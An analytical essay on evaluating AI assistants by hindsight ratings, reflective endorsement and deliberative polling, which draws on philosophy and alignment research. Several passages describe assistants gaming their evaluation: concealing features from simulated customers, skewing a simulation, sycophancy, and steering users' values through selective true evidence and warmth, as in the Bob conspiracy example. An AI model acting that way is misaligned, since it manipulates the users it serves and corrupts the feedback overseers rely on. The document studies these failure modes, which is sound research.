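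Ratings can also change when the AI's answers have had no consequences. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI model every day for five days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A developer who compares a first rating with a later one needs a control group to separate the effects of familiarity from those of the results.

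*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) treats the user's next message as hindsight. If a user asks a question, gets a paragraph and replies that she wanted only yes or no, the method computes how probable each word of the answer would have been if the model had been given her reply beforehand. Where the probability drops, it treats the word as part of the mistake. This is fast and precise, but most next messages arrive before the user has done anything with the answer, so they are closer to momentary approval than to considered interests. An exception is the message a programmer sends after running the code and getting an error.

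### Sound advice with an unlucky result

A person who knows the outcome can hold bad luck against the adviser. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. Participants knew everything the doctor had known, and rated the quality of his thinking from −3 to 3.

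The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Only 20 students took part, and each judged both versions, so some repeated their earlier answer. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom read about only one outcome. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed.

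Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said the outcome ought not to count, but their ratings still depended on it. Aiyer and colleagues found the same effect among people who said this, although most of their participants thought the outcome should count. So telling raters to ignore luck is unlikely to be enough.

Baron and Hershey thought it was sometimes reasonable to judge a decision by its results. If the decision-maker knew more than the judge does, a bad result is some evidence that he took a risk he knew about, and the evidence is stronger when he has a motive to mislead. The television shop fits this description. The chatbot has information about the features that the customer lacks, and ordinary training gives it an incentive to misdescribe them. Luck also plays almost no part, because a television either plays 3D films or it doesn't. So the experiments by Liang and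 colleagues show that hindsight works where results are fair evidence, but not how well it works when results depend on chance.

When a woman sends an angry message to her brother, the outcome depends a great deal on chance. The assistant knows only what she has told it, and her brother may answer badly because he has had a bad day. Suppose Draft B, which includes a warning, leads to a reconciliation 70 per cent of the time, and Draft A 50 per cent. She gives a rating of 9 out of 10 after a reconciliation and 2 after silence. If the developer simulates one outcome for each draft, the worse draft gets the higher rating 15 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.3). Over many simulations, the average ratings approach 6.9 for Draft B and 5.5 for Draft A.

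Averaging removes the luck here, provided the simulated probabilities are about right and the averaging comes before the comparison. In the surgery example, the man can expect 10 more years without the operation and 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 with it. If a successful operation added only six months instead of five years, he could expect 0.92 × 10.5 = 9.7 years with it, so on length of life alone he should refuse. But if a developer simulates one outcome for each choice and asks which is better, the operation comes out better 92 per cent of the time. Reward models usually learn from choices like these, which don't record that the other 8 per cent of patients died. To take those deaths into account, a rater would have to see the whole range of outcomes for each answer before choosing.

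Capturing rare disasters also takes many simulations, since ten runs of the operation would include no deaths 43 per cent of the time. Averaging also cannot correct a rater who scores individual outcomes badly. If people punish an adviser more for a risk that failed than for an opportunity he missed, the average score will still favour timid advice.

### How raters differ from voters

Retrospective voters live with the results they judge. A city's residents drive on its roads and drink its water, and nearly all the adults affected can vote. In hindsight simulation, nobody experiences the result, because a language model generates both the result and the feedback on it. A real user who rates an answer a month later has lived with its consequences, but she is usually the only person who can rate it. If she used the answer to write a message to her brother, for example, he doesn't get to rate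 it, even though it affected him too.

Simulation makes it easier to assign credit than experience does. A voter has one vote to judge thousands of decisions, and she can't rerun the last four years under another president to find out how much of the economic growth he caused. A developer running a simulation can hold the situation fixed and change only the assistant's answer. Real users can assign credit more easily than voters but less easily than developers. A woman who asked an assistant, two friends and her mother about a quarrel will struggle to say whose advice helped.

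Simulation also helps with prevented harm, which voters tend to miss. If an assistant talks someone out of a bad investment, nothing visible happens to her, but a simulation can show what she would have lost. Liang and colleagues did not use simulation this way with their human participants. Those who bought nothing learned nothing further, so a chatbot that had put them off a good purchase would have escaped blame.

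A simulated verdict arrives within minutes, while an election may be four years away. Politicians have an incentive to pander when voters won't learn the result before they vote. Simulation weakens that incentive for a chatbot, because a simulated customer always learns something about the result. But the dishwasher case shows that she has to learn enough, since a chatbot can gain from concealing whatever the simulation leaves out.

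With real users the delay returns, and so does the tendency of voters to give too much weight to recent events. A woman who rates the exchange after a month may go by how her brother behaved last week. It may help to show her the whole record, including the original conversation, before she rates the exchange, just as showing voters the whole record helped them judge economic growth. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' extension displayed the old answer and a summary of what the user had done since, and some participants said this helped them reconstruct their reasoning. If a rating arrives after a year, the developer may have already replaced the model, but the rating can still help train its successor.

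The two differ most in their sanctions. An official knows that voters can remove him, so he has a reason to plan ahead. A low hindsight rating makes one kind of answer slightly less likely in future. The model doesn't have to fear anything for this to happen, so training can work even on a system that doesn't care whether it is replaced. But a low rating puts no pressure on the developer, who decides whether to collect hindsight ratings, how long to wait and how much they should count. A developer who also runs the simulation is like a president who compiles the economic statistics by which voters will judge him. Outsiders would need to compare the simulated outcomes with real ones before they could trust the simulation.

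### The message to the brother

Hindsight suits this case fairly well. The woman sends the message, her brother replies or doesn't, and within days she has a view about it. People do form such views, as shown by the Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted. Ratings collected after many such quarrels would show which kinds of draft people tend to regret.

Simulating the outcome is harder here than in the shop, where the world model had a table of features and didn't need the conversation. All the available information about this brother comes from the conversation. If the world model is given all of it, the assistant can influence the simulation by calling him selfish. A selfish simulated brother will make a harsh message look reasonable, and the protection against inflated hopes would be lost.

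A developer could give the world model only what the woman wrote before the assistant first replied. The assistant could not then manipulate the simulation, but the simulated brother would still be based on what she wrote while furious. It might be better to simulate many possible brothers, including one who is in trouble at work and one who really is selfish, and average the results. The resulting score would describe how such a message usually turns out in families like hers. That is useful for training, which sets the assistant's habits for many users, but less useful for predicting how her own brother would react.

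She may also be satisfied later with a message that hurt her brother badly but got him to look after their father, so her rating would leave out that harm. Burke's rule that constituents cannot authorise their representative to wrong other people would still apply, and a developer would have to enforce it separately.

### The answer about the minimum wage

The campaigner who asks whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment will probably never experience a consequence he could trace to the answer. Suppose what he says and does afterwards changes the chance that the law passes by one in a million. If the developer simulates his future once after the plain no and once after the mixed answer, the law will have the same fate in practically every pair. Even if the law turns out badly, he has no reason to prefer either answer, because it would have turned out the same way after the other.

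The remaining differences are personal, such as a lost debate or annoyed allies, and they depend on who he talks to. If he only talks to people who agree with him, he could rate the one-sided answer highly for years.

Instead of relying on his judgment, a developer might try to simulate the law's effect on employment. But the world model would need an assumption about how employers respond to a higher minimum wage, which is the question he asked. The plain no will look harmful if the model assumes that employers cut jobs, and fine if it assumes that they don't. The simulated outcome would therefore reflect the developer's assumption and would not be evidence of the law's effect.

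Retrospective voting works somewhat better on this question. A government that raises the minimum wage has changed something that many people can feel, and voters can hold it responsible, even if they can't fully separate the effects of the raise from those of a recession. Economists can compare places that raised the wage with places that didn't. None of this evidence depends on the campaigner's own experience, so an assistant can learn directly from the research without anyone's hindsight rating. Where studies conflict, or where people disagree about how to weigh one worker's higher pay against another's lost job, a developer can't learn which answer to reward by waiting for results.

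## Reflective endorsement: what a person would approve after careful thought

The campaigner who asked about the minimum wage can judge the answer he got without waiting for results. He could spend an evening reading the research and hearing from economists who disagree with each other, then decide which answer he would rather have had. Reflective endorsement is the approval he gives after this kind of reflection, or would give if he did it.

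### Reflection that happens and reflection that someone predicts

In actual reflection, people think the matter over themselves. The woman who was furious with her brother, for example, sleeps on it and comes to prefer Draft B, with its warning. A developer can learn her considered view by asking her the next morning.

Hypothetical reflection is what someone else predicts she would conclude. An assistant that answers her that evening has to rely on such a prediction, because she hasn't slept yet. The prediction differs from an estimate of her interests because she can prove it wrong. If the developer predicts that she will endorse Draft B in the morning and she doesn't, the prediction was wrong. But a developer who believes that the calm Draft C is good for her can keep believing it whatever she thinks in the morning.

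Changes of mind are hard to predict accurately enough to act on when most people don't change their minds. Suppose 1,000 users approve an answer, and 100 of them would withdraw their approval after careful thought. A developer's predictor correctly flags 80 of those 100, but also flags 90 of the other 900. It is right about 890 users, fewer than the 900 it would get right by assuming that nobody changes their mind. Of the 170 users it flags, 90 would have stood by their first view, so an assistant that overrode every flagged user would be wrong more often than right. If the assistant only mentioned a possible problem, those 90 people would spend a few extra seconds reading.

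### A person's good as her better-informed self would see it

Many philosophers have used hypothetical reflection to define what is good for a person. Peter Railton set out an influential version, known as a full-information account, in his 1986 papers *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines an improved Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so, on Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

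Railton looks at what the improved person would want the actual person to want, rather than what he would want for himself. A traveller who knew every street would not need a map, but he would want his actual, lost self to have one.

The argument for such an account has four premises:

1. What is good for a person has to connect with what she could care about, and can't be imposed by a standard that would leave her cold.
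2. Her present wants can rest on ignorance, poor imagination or bad reasoning.
3. Correcting those faults leaves wants that still have authority for her.
4. There is a definite answer to what the corrected person would want her actual self to want.

If all four hold, her good is whatever that corrected self would want for her. This would suit a developer well because it explains how a user can be wrong about her own good without making the developer's values the standard. There is a separate dispute about whether idealising her preferences this way is still paternalistic.

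### Lives that nobody could compare

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued against the fourth premise. To say which of her possible lives would be best, the improved person needs to know what each would be like. Descriptions don't seem to be enough, since reading about parenthood or deafness leaves out much of what matters about them. So she must somehow experience each life.

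If she lives them one after another, her memories of the earlier lives distort her experience of the later ones. Someone who remembers years in a modern city can't find out what life is like for an Amish farmer who has known nothing else, because not knowing the alternatives is part of that life. Perhaps she could forget each life before she begins the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that anybody could take in so many lives at once, or that we should trust the preferences of someone who had done so. He also suggested that the improved self might see the actual person's life much as we see life after serious brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

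Connie Rosati raised a related objection to the third premise in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People appreciate lives through their own personalities. A guarded woman and a trusting one will find different things in the same friendship, and no one can be both at once. Giving a woman the capacity to appreciate every possible life would therefore change her character, perhaps so much that she would no longer share the concerns of the original woman she is supposed to advise. The original woman could reasonably ask why the changed woman's wishes should determine what is good for her.

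Railton's formula provides part of a reply to Rosati. The adviser recommends what she wants for the actual woman, with her actual temperament, rather than what she herself would enjoy. This deals with cases in which the two merely have different tastes. The reply is incomplete because the adviser's new character also affects what she wants for other people, including her former self.

Another reply is to replace the single adviser with a panel whose members have each lived one of the possible lives. But the panel has to combine its members' views, and a majority vote may not settle the matter. Suppose three advisers rank three careers. The first ranks them teaching, farming, music; the second farming, music, teaching; and the third music, teaching, farming. By two votes to one, teaching beats farming, farming beats music, and music beats teaching. No career beats both of the others, so the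 panel needs a further rule to choose one.

For everyday purposes, the most useful reply is to drop the requirement of full information. Lonnie needs one fact about milk. The woman with the brother might need three or four, such as what kind of week he has had and how he usually takes criticism. A developer could add relevant facts until further ones stop changing her answer, and nobody would have to live as an Amish farmer. This works better as a practical method than as a defense of the definition. It suits decisions where her character stays the same as her information improves, such as those about a message or a television, but it works badly when she asks whether to have a child.

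### Extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), as a goal for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world, not for chat assistants. Under his proposal, the AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

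Yudkowsky's simplest illustration has two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You want the diamond and ask for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He says your decision is to take A, while your volition is to have B. Anyone who knew where the diamond was could work out that you would want B.

Most cases are harder, and he named three reasons. In his terms, the prediction may be very uncertain (spread), the person's wishes may contradict one another (muddle), and the conclusion may be far from anything she would now recognise as her wish (distance). The box B case has almost none of these, since you would agree as soon as someone opened the lid. The message to the brother has some spread and a good deal of muddle, because she wants both to hurt him and to keep him in her life.

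Rosati's objection applies directly to extrapolation over a long distance. Yudkowsky's formula includes the wish to be a better person as well as a better-informed one, so the extrapolated people may differ from us in their values too. He also left open how an AI would compute the extrapolation, so a developer in 2026 can't train directly on the target he proposed.

### Getting a random sample of people to think

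Political scientists have a working method for finding out what people think after they have actually reflected. James Fishkin proposed deliberative polling in 1988 because ordinary polls often record opinions that people form on the spot about questions they have hardly considered.

The organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite the respondents to spend a weekend together. Beforehand, they send the respondents briefing materials with the main arguments on each side. An advisory group of people with opposing views checks these materials for balance. At the event, the participants talk in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions for competing experts. At the end, they privately answer the original questionnaire again. They don't have to reach a consensus, and the change in their answers is the main result.

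The largest well-known American example is America in One Room, held near Dallas in September 2019. More than 500 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, while a control group stayed at home and answered the same questions. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the 26 proposals that had divided them most sharply. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to come legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage also fell.

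Because the control group answered the same questions, the week's news can't explain these changes. About a year later, the participants' voting intentions still differed from those of the control group, so the weekend had some lasting effect. But the two surveys alone can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer argued in *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003) that people do much of their deliberating in their own heads, before the group discussion. They studied a citizens' jury on the future of a road through rainforest in Queensland and found that the jurors' views changed more while they were taking in information than while they were debating it.

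An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, suggests a larger role for the event itself. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) had participants discuss two local issues, the expansion of an airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half discussed the airport first, the other half revenue sharing, and everyone answered questions between the two discussions. Both halves had been through the same preparation, so any difference in their answers came from what they had just discussed. The discussions had a large effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but only a slight effect on views about the airport, which was already a familiar dispute. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the small groups from that of the expert panels.

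If reading changes people's minds, whoever writes the briefing has a lot of power over the result. If group discussion does, people may be giving in to social pressure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme as they talk. Fishkin answers that random groups contain people who disagree, that moderators stop anyone from dominating, and that the final questionnaire is private.

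Goodin and Niemeyer's result is the more convenient one for a developer, because giving each rater a balanced dossier and an hour to read it is cheaper than bringing raters together for a weekend.

### A dialogue that teaches a reward model

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model question people one at a time to get them to reflect. They wanted a separate reward model for each person, because people disagree about values and a single model fitted to everyone tends to suppress minority views. They also thought people facing an unfamiliar question often have to work out their preferences before they can report them.

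In their main study, the participant watches a simulated agent picking apples and collecting rubbish among other agents, each with its own orchard. She has to decide when its behaviour is respectful:

1. The program shows her a few contrasting examples, and she judges each one and explains why.
2. A language model guesses which features she is relying on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests others.
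3. She responds to each suggestion. If this has changed her idea of respect, she goes back and judges the examples again.
4. The program picks a new example about which its prediction is least certain, and asks her to judge and explain that one too.

Afterwards, a language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to classify new behaviour as respectful or not. The program finds the least certain example by calculating 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". An example at 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, while one at 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.1, so she spends her time on the first.

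Blair and colleagues tested the method on 21 people from the University of Waterloo. They compared it with a similar system that collected judgements and explanations but left out the reflective dialogue. The reflective version predicted people's judgements of new examples with 68 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for the other, on a measure where guessing would score 50 per cent. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the two systems scored 65 and 53 per cent respectively.

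The dialogues took about 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. That is much longer than it takes to click a thumbs button, but a thousand 16-minute dialogues would need only about 270 hours of people's time. Blair and colleagues think a bigger obstacle is the cost of repeatedly running a language model over every conversation during training.

The researchers also tested a less demanding alternative to the dialogue. Participants labelled 50 examples after the dialogue, and small neural networks were trained on up to 30 of each person's labels. At the average speed, 30 labels take about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. A network trained on one person's labels reached 59 per cent for the orchard, well below the dialogue, and 79 per cent for the car, well above it. Reflection seems most worthwhile when people differ a lot and only a few examples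 are available.

The gain is also hard to interpret. Both systems had to predict labels that participants gave after the dialogue, and several participants had changed their definition of respect in response to the language model's suggestions. Only the reflective system had a record of that change, so it may have predicted the labels better partly because the dialogue had helped to produce them. Nobody checked a week later whether participants would still give the same labels. The studies concerned apples and cars, so they don't show how well the method would work on an assistant's answers, a question Blair and colleagues leave to future research.

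### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies mostly on hypothetical reflection. When someone asks for help, Claude should consider several things, including the person's immediate desires, the final goals behind the request, their right to make decisions within their own life, and their wellbeing. On wellbeing, Claude should weigh "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests".

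The passage on reliance is more specific. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply write it if she would endorse that reliance on reflection. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, as a trusted friend does, and not because they feel compelled to.

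Of the people in these examples, only the woman who said she wanted to learn has told Claude her considered view. Claude has to predict what the others would say. Anthropic limits this prediction by telling Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. For judging what is good for someone, Anthropic points Claude to humanity's accumulated wisdom, according to which flattery and fostering isolation are corrosive and moralising is disrespectful. This standard is closer to estimated interests, since it draws on what people in general have learned about being good company rather than on what this user would say.

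OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a new passage on reflection, in which OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities matter most. But a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces her judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore asks the model to consider how the user might respond if she had relevant information, saw consequences she had overlooked, or thought more slowly.

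OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This favours Draft B over Draft C for the message to the brother. It is also consistent with the arithmetic of predicted changes of mind.

The new text also covers sycophancy on political subjects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. In one example, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on the powers of government agencies. The good answer gives the views of the decision's supporters and critics, and the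 bad one quietly takes the Democratic side. OpenAI in effect lets momentary approval shape an answer's tone, though not its balance, by treating users' feedback and context as evidence of the style they like.

Considered wishes sometimes come before the impulse rather than after it. Thezvi discusses a user who tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check with her if she simply asks, which protects her if she has forgotten her resolution. If she says she wants the cake despite her earlier instruction, the model should order it. Thezvi would prefer to let people bind themselves more firmly, at least with some added friction.

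### From a document to a trained model

Neither company has published enough for outsiders to tell how much these sentences change a model's behaviour, though Anthropic has described more of the process. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that the company uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training data, including material that helps Claude learn the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers.

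A phrase such as "endorse on reflection" could enter preference-based training through the rankings. Claude might compare two answers to a lonely user and rank higher the one that she would approve of after thinking it over. Claude would then be predicting her considered view without her having reflected, and a later model would learn from that prediction. Anthropic doesn't say how many such rankings there are or how much weight they get relative to human ratings. It also doesn't report any test of whether they match what people conclude when they do reflect. It does warn that the model's behavior can differ from what it intends.

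OpenAI has given less detail about the new text. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the update, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them learn the principles. The compliance tests that Guo and Wolfe published in March used an earlier version of the text, so they don't measure how well models follow the passage about the angry email.

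*SpecEval* recounts that an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic even though the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. This is a reason not to assume that a model will follow a written spec when the spec conflicts with ratings. A sentence about reflection in the spec can steer a model only as far as some part of training rewards the model for acting on it.

### The answer about the minimum wage

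Simulated outcomes couldn't distinguish the plain no from the mixed answer, but the campaigner can on reflection, because this only requires seeing what each answer included and left out.

A developer could borrow the procedure of deliberative polling by recruiting a few hundred people with different views on the minimum wage and giving them a short dossier checked by economists on both sides. Participants could question the economists, then read the two answers and choose one. A reward model trained on their choices would predict what people of various opinions want from an answer once they know the subject. Most participants would probably prefer the mixed answer, since they would notice the studies that the plain "no" leaves out.

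Reading alone might not be enough. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students two studies on whether the death penalty deters murder, one on each side. Supporters and opponents each found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and on average reported that their original view had grown stronger. The campaigner could easily do the same with studies of employment. Unlike reading a dossier, deliberative polling puts him in a room with people who will object, which may be a good reason to pay for it after all.

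Reflection also can't settle the facts. If the published research on employment is wrong, careful readers who rely on it will be wrong too, even if several hundred of them agree. Their endorsement is still a good sign that an answer fairly represents the available evidence, and an assistant that has to answer today can't be expected to do more.

### What thinking leaves out

Railton gave experience a large role in how people discover their interests. Without any advice from Lonnie-Plus, Lonnie can happen to drink something clear, feel better, and want it the next time. Someone who only reflects is limited to what she already knows or can look up, and doesn't get this kind of correction from experience.

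The woman can think about her brother all night without learning how he will take the message. She may reasonably conclude that a frank quarrel would clear the air, and then find that he stops calling. Her reflective endorsement the next morning might therefore be wrong in a way that more thinking would not reveal. A hindsight rating would take his reaction into account, but it would also be affected by bad luck.

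Experience also teaches people how much something matters to them. The campaigner might read in his dossier that an increase would cut the hours of one restaurant worker in fifty, and decide after honest thought that the gain to the other forty-nine is worth it. A waitress who has lost those hours knows which bill she now pays late. He could learn some of that by asking her, which is one advantage of a random sample of people over one man reading alone.

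## When the AI changes the person who judges it

A campaigner can change his mind about the minimum wage after talking to a waitress who has lost her hours, or after talking to an AI assistant every evening. If he then judges the assistant by standards he got from it, waiting longer or thinking harder won't make his judgement independent of it. A later or more reflective rating is a better target than momentary approval only if the standards behind it came from somewhere other than the assistant.

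An AI can change people's values as well as their factual beliefs, which was the problem for the Claude users who acted on false beliefs and never regretted it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tracked people's ratings of immorality and punishment in two conditions, and concludes that a chatbot can lastingly shift moral values in a chosen direction. This is evidence that chatbots can have such influence, but not that ordinary assistants often do. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that this kind of influence matters for training because, if a system's operation produces people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them.

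### A change of mind that he welcomes

Suppose the campaigner talks to one assistant most evenings for a year, then leaves the campaign. The assistant never told him anything false, but it more often mentioned studies that found job losses than studies that found none, responded more warmly when he expressed doubts, and often brought up how fast his children were growing.

He gave most of the conversations a thumbs-up. A year later he sees more of his children and is glad he left, and after thinking it over for a quiet weekend he still believes it was right. His momentary approval, hindsight rating and reflective endorsement all favour the assistant, although he would have objected in January.

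This can happen without anyone intending it. People who have given up a frustrating campaign may give higher ratings, and training would then reinforce whatever led them to give up.

An evening class in economics could also have led him to leave the campaign, and most people would call that education. To explain how the assistant's influence differs, we might ask whether the assistant told him the truth, whether he could inspect its reasons, whether his earlier self would approve, or what he would have come to believe without it.

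### Truth and reasons

Truth alone is too weak a test, because a selection of true statements can mislead. Suppose he starts out thinking the law has a 50 per cent chance of costing jobs, and that a study is twice as likely to be right as wrong. Reading six independent studies that found job losses would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If six other equally good studies found no losses, reading all twelve would have left him at 50 per cent.

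A good teacher would teach something different if the evidence were different. A developer can test whether an assistant would do the same by giving it invented research that supports the opposite conclusion. If the assistant still leads simulated campaigners to quit the campaign, it isn't responding to the evidence.

True statements can also change what someone wants without giving him a reason to change. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they think they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The assistant might truthfully tell the campaigner that his bill has little chance of passing, and he might then come to feel it was never worth passing. Elster thought that such changes, unlike learning, tend to reverse when circumstances do. If the bill's prospects improve and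 the campaigner's enthusiasm returns, he had probably adapted to a disappointment rather than learned anything about wages.

Letting him inspect the assistant's reasons is a better safeguard against selective evidence. The developer could show him the six missing studies and the pattern in the assistant's warmth, then ask whether he still wants to leave. If he does, that is better evidence than his satisfaction alone. But he would judge those reasons by his new standards. If the year has made him care less about low-paid workers, the missing studies will matter less to him than they would have in January.

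Sharma and colleagues needed a rule of this kind for their classifier. They did not count a change of values as distortion if the user reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that the new view was authentically hers, or if the change followed naturally from correcting a factual mistake. These rules are sensible for sorting conversations, but a person whom an assistant has thoroughly persuaded may also feel that her new view is authentic, so that feeling can't distinguish her from someone who reflected and changed her mind.

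### The earlier self and the life without the assistant

Asking the January campaigner avoids relying on standards that the assistant has changed. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

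The January campaigner would probably object to leaving however he came to that decision, even if a fair course in economics persuaded him. Letting a person's earlier self veto later conclusions can therefore block education as well as manipulation.

Paul's earlier book *Transformative Experience* (2014) helps show when the veto should count for less. She argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. If the campaigner had left because his first child was born, his earlier self would have been judging a life he could not yet understand. Leaving after a year of arguments about wages is different, because he could have followed those arguments in January.

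His earlier self could also approve a method without approving its result. Many campaigners would agree in advance to hear the best evidence on both sides, knowing it might change their minds, but few would agree to an assistant that picks studies from only one side and becomes friendlier whenever they waver. This version of the test permits the evening class and rules out the assistant, though it depends on someone describing the method honestly beforehand.

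It is harder to find out what he would have believed without the assistant. A developer could randomly give some campaigners an assistant that doesn't discuss their cause, and compare the groups' views after a year. This would show the assistant's average influence, but not whether that influence was good. Without the assistant, he would have spent those evenings with other campaigners, who would also have influenced him.

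### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show mathematically how much depends on which version of a person judges the system. The usual model of a system in training has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes any beliefs, preferences and emotions that affect how he evaluates the system. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ. They call the expanded model a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process.

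A developer who uses this model has to choose which θ scores each step. If there are H steps, three of the options are

initial: every step scored by θ₀, the person's state at the start

final: every step scored by θ_H, his state at the end

natural: each step scored by the state he would have been in at that point if the system had done nothing

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob gives 10 to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob gives −100 to doing nothing and 100 to conspiracy theories. Over five steps, the totals are:

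| Bob at the start | Bob who judges | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Initial | 50 | −500 |
| Natural | Final | 50 | 500 |
| Natural | Naturally changing | 50 | −500 |
| Influenced | Initial | −500 | 500 |
| Influenced | Final | 50 | 500 |
| Influenced | Naturally changing | −60 | −300 |

Judging by Bob's final preferences rewards the system for turning him into a conspiracy theorist, because the Bob it creates gives it higher scores, 100 rather than 10. This incentive exists even over a single step. A developer who collects hindsight ratings or reflective endorsements from an assistant's long-term users is also judging by final preferences. The television shop was safer because the researchers had fixed the customer's requirement in advance, so the chatbot could not earn a better rating by persuading her that she didn't need 3D.

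Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it rewards the system for keeping him one, and even for drawing him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this problem "reward lock-in". Retraining on fresh ratings may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

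Judging the system by Bob's natural preferences, which change as they would if he were left alone, lets him recover. Starting from influenced Bob, the highest total is 140, which the system gets by showing him one more conspiracy theory and then stopping. But natural preferences can also be a bad guide. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him, but as a poet he would be miserable and score every step −10. Left alone, he would go on longing to be a poet, so his initial and natural preferences agree. Judged by either, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him writing.

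Judging the assistant by the campaigner's final preferences rewards it for persuading him to leave the campaign. Judging it by his initial preferences rewards it for keeping him there, even if good new evidence would have changed his mind. Judging it by his natural preferences makes the standard whatever he would have thought after another year among campaigners.

Which action scores higher also depends on how long a developer measures approval. Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and scores each step according to how he feels at that step. Over two steps, conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, conspiracy theories score 100 and doing nothing scores 30. A longer period gives slow influence time to raise the score, but a short period misses delayed harms, such as the trust a website loses through misleading headlines. Replacing ratings given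 after a minute with ratings given after a year therefore reduces the reward for tricks that work only briefly, but may increase the reward for slow persuasion.

### The same numbers for a welcome change

Carroll and colleagues then use the numbers from Bob's example in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, or leave her alone. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, and she wants the trainer to urge her even on days when she is too tired to want it.

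Many people would say that the trainer should trust the later Diana but that the other system should not trust the later Bob. But the two cases have the same actions, the same scores and the same changes from one state to the other, so no rule that uses only these can give different verdicts. The developer needs more information, such as how the change came about or whether Diana had asked for help getting fit. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not let people directly express preferences about being changed.

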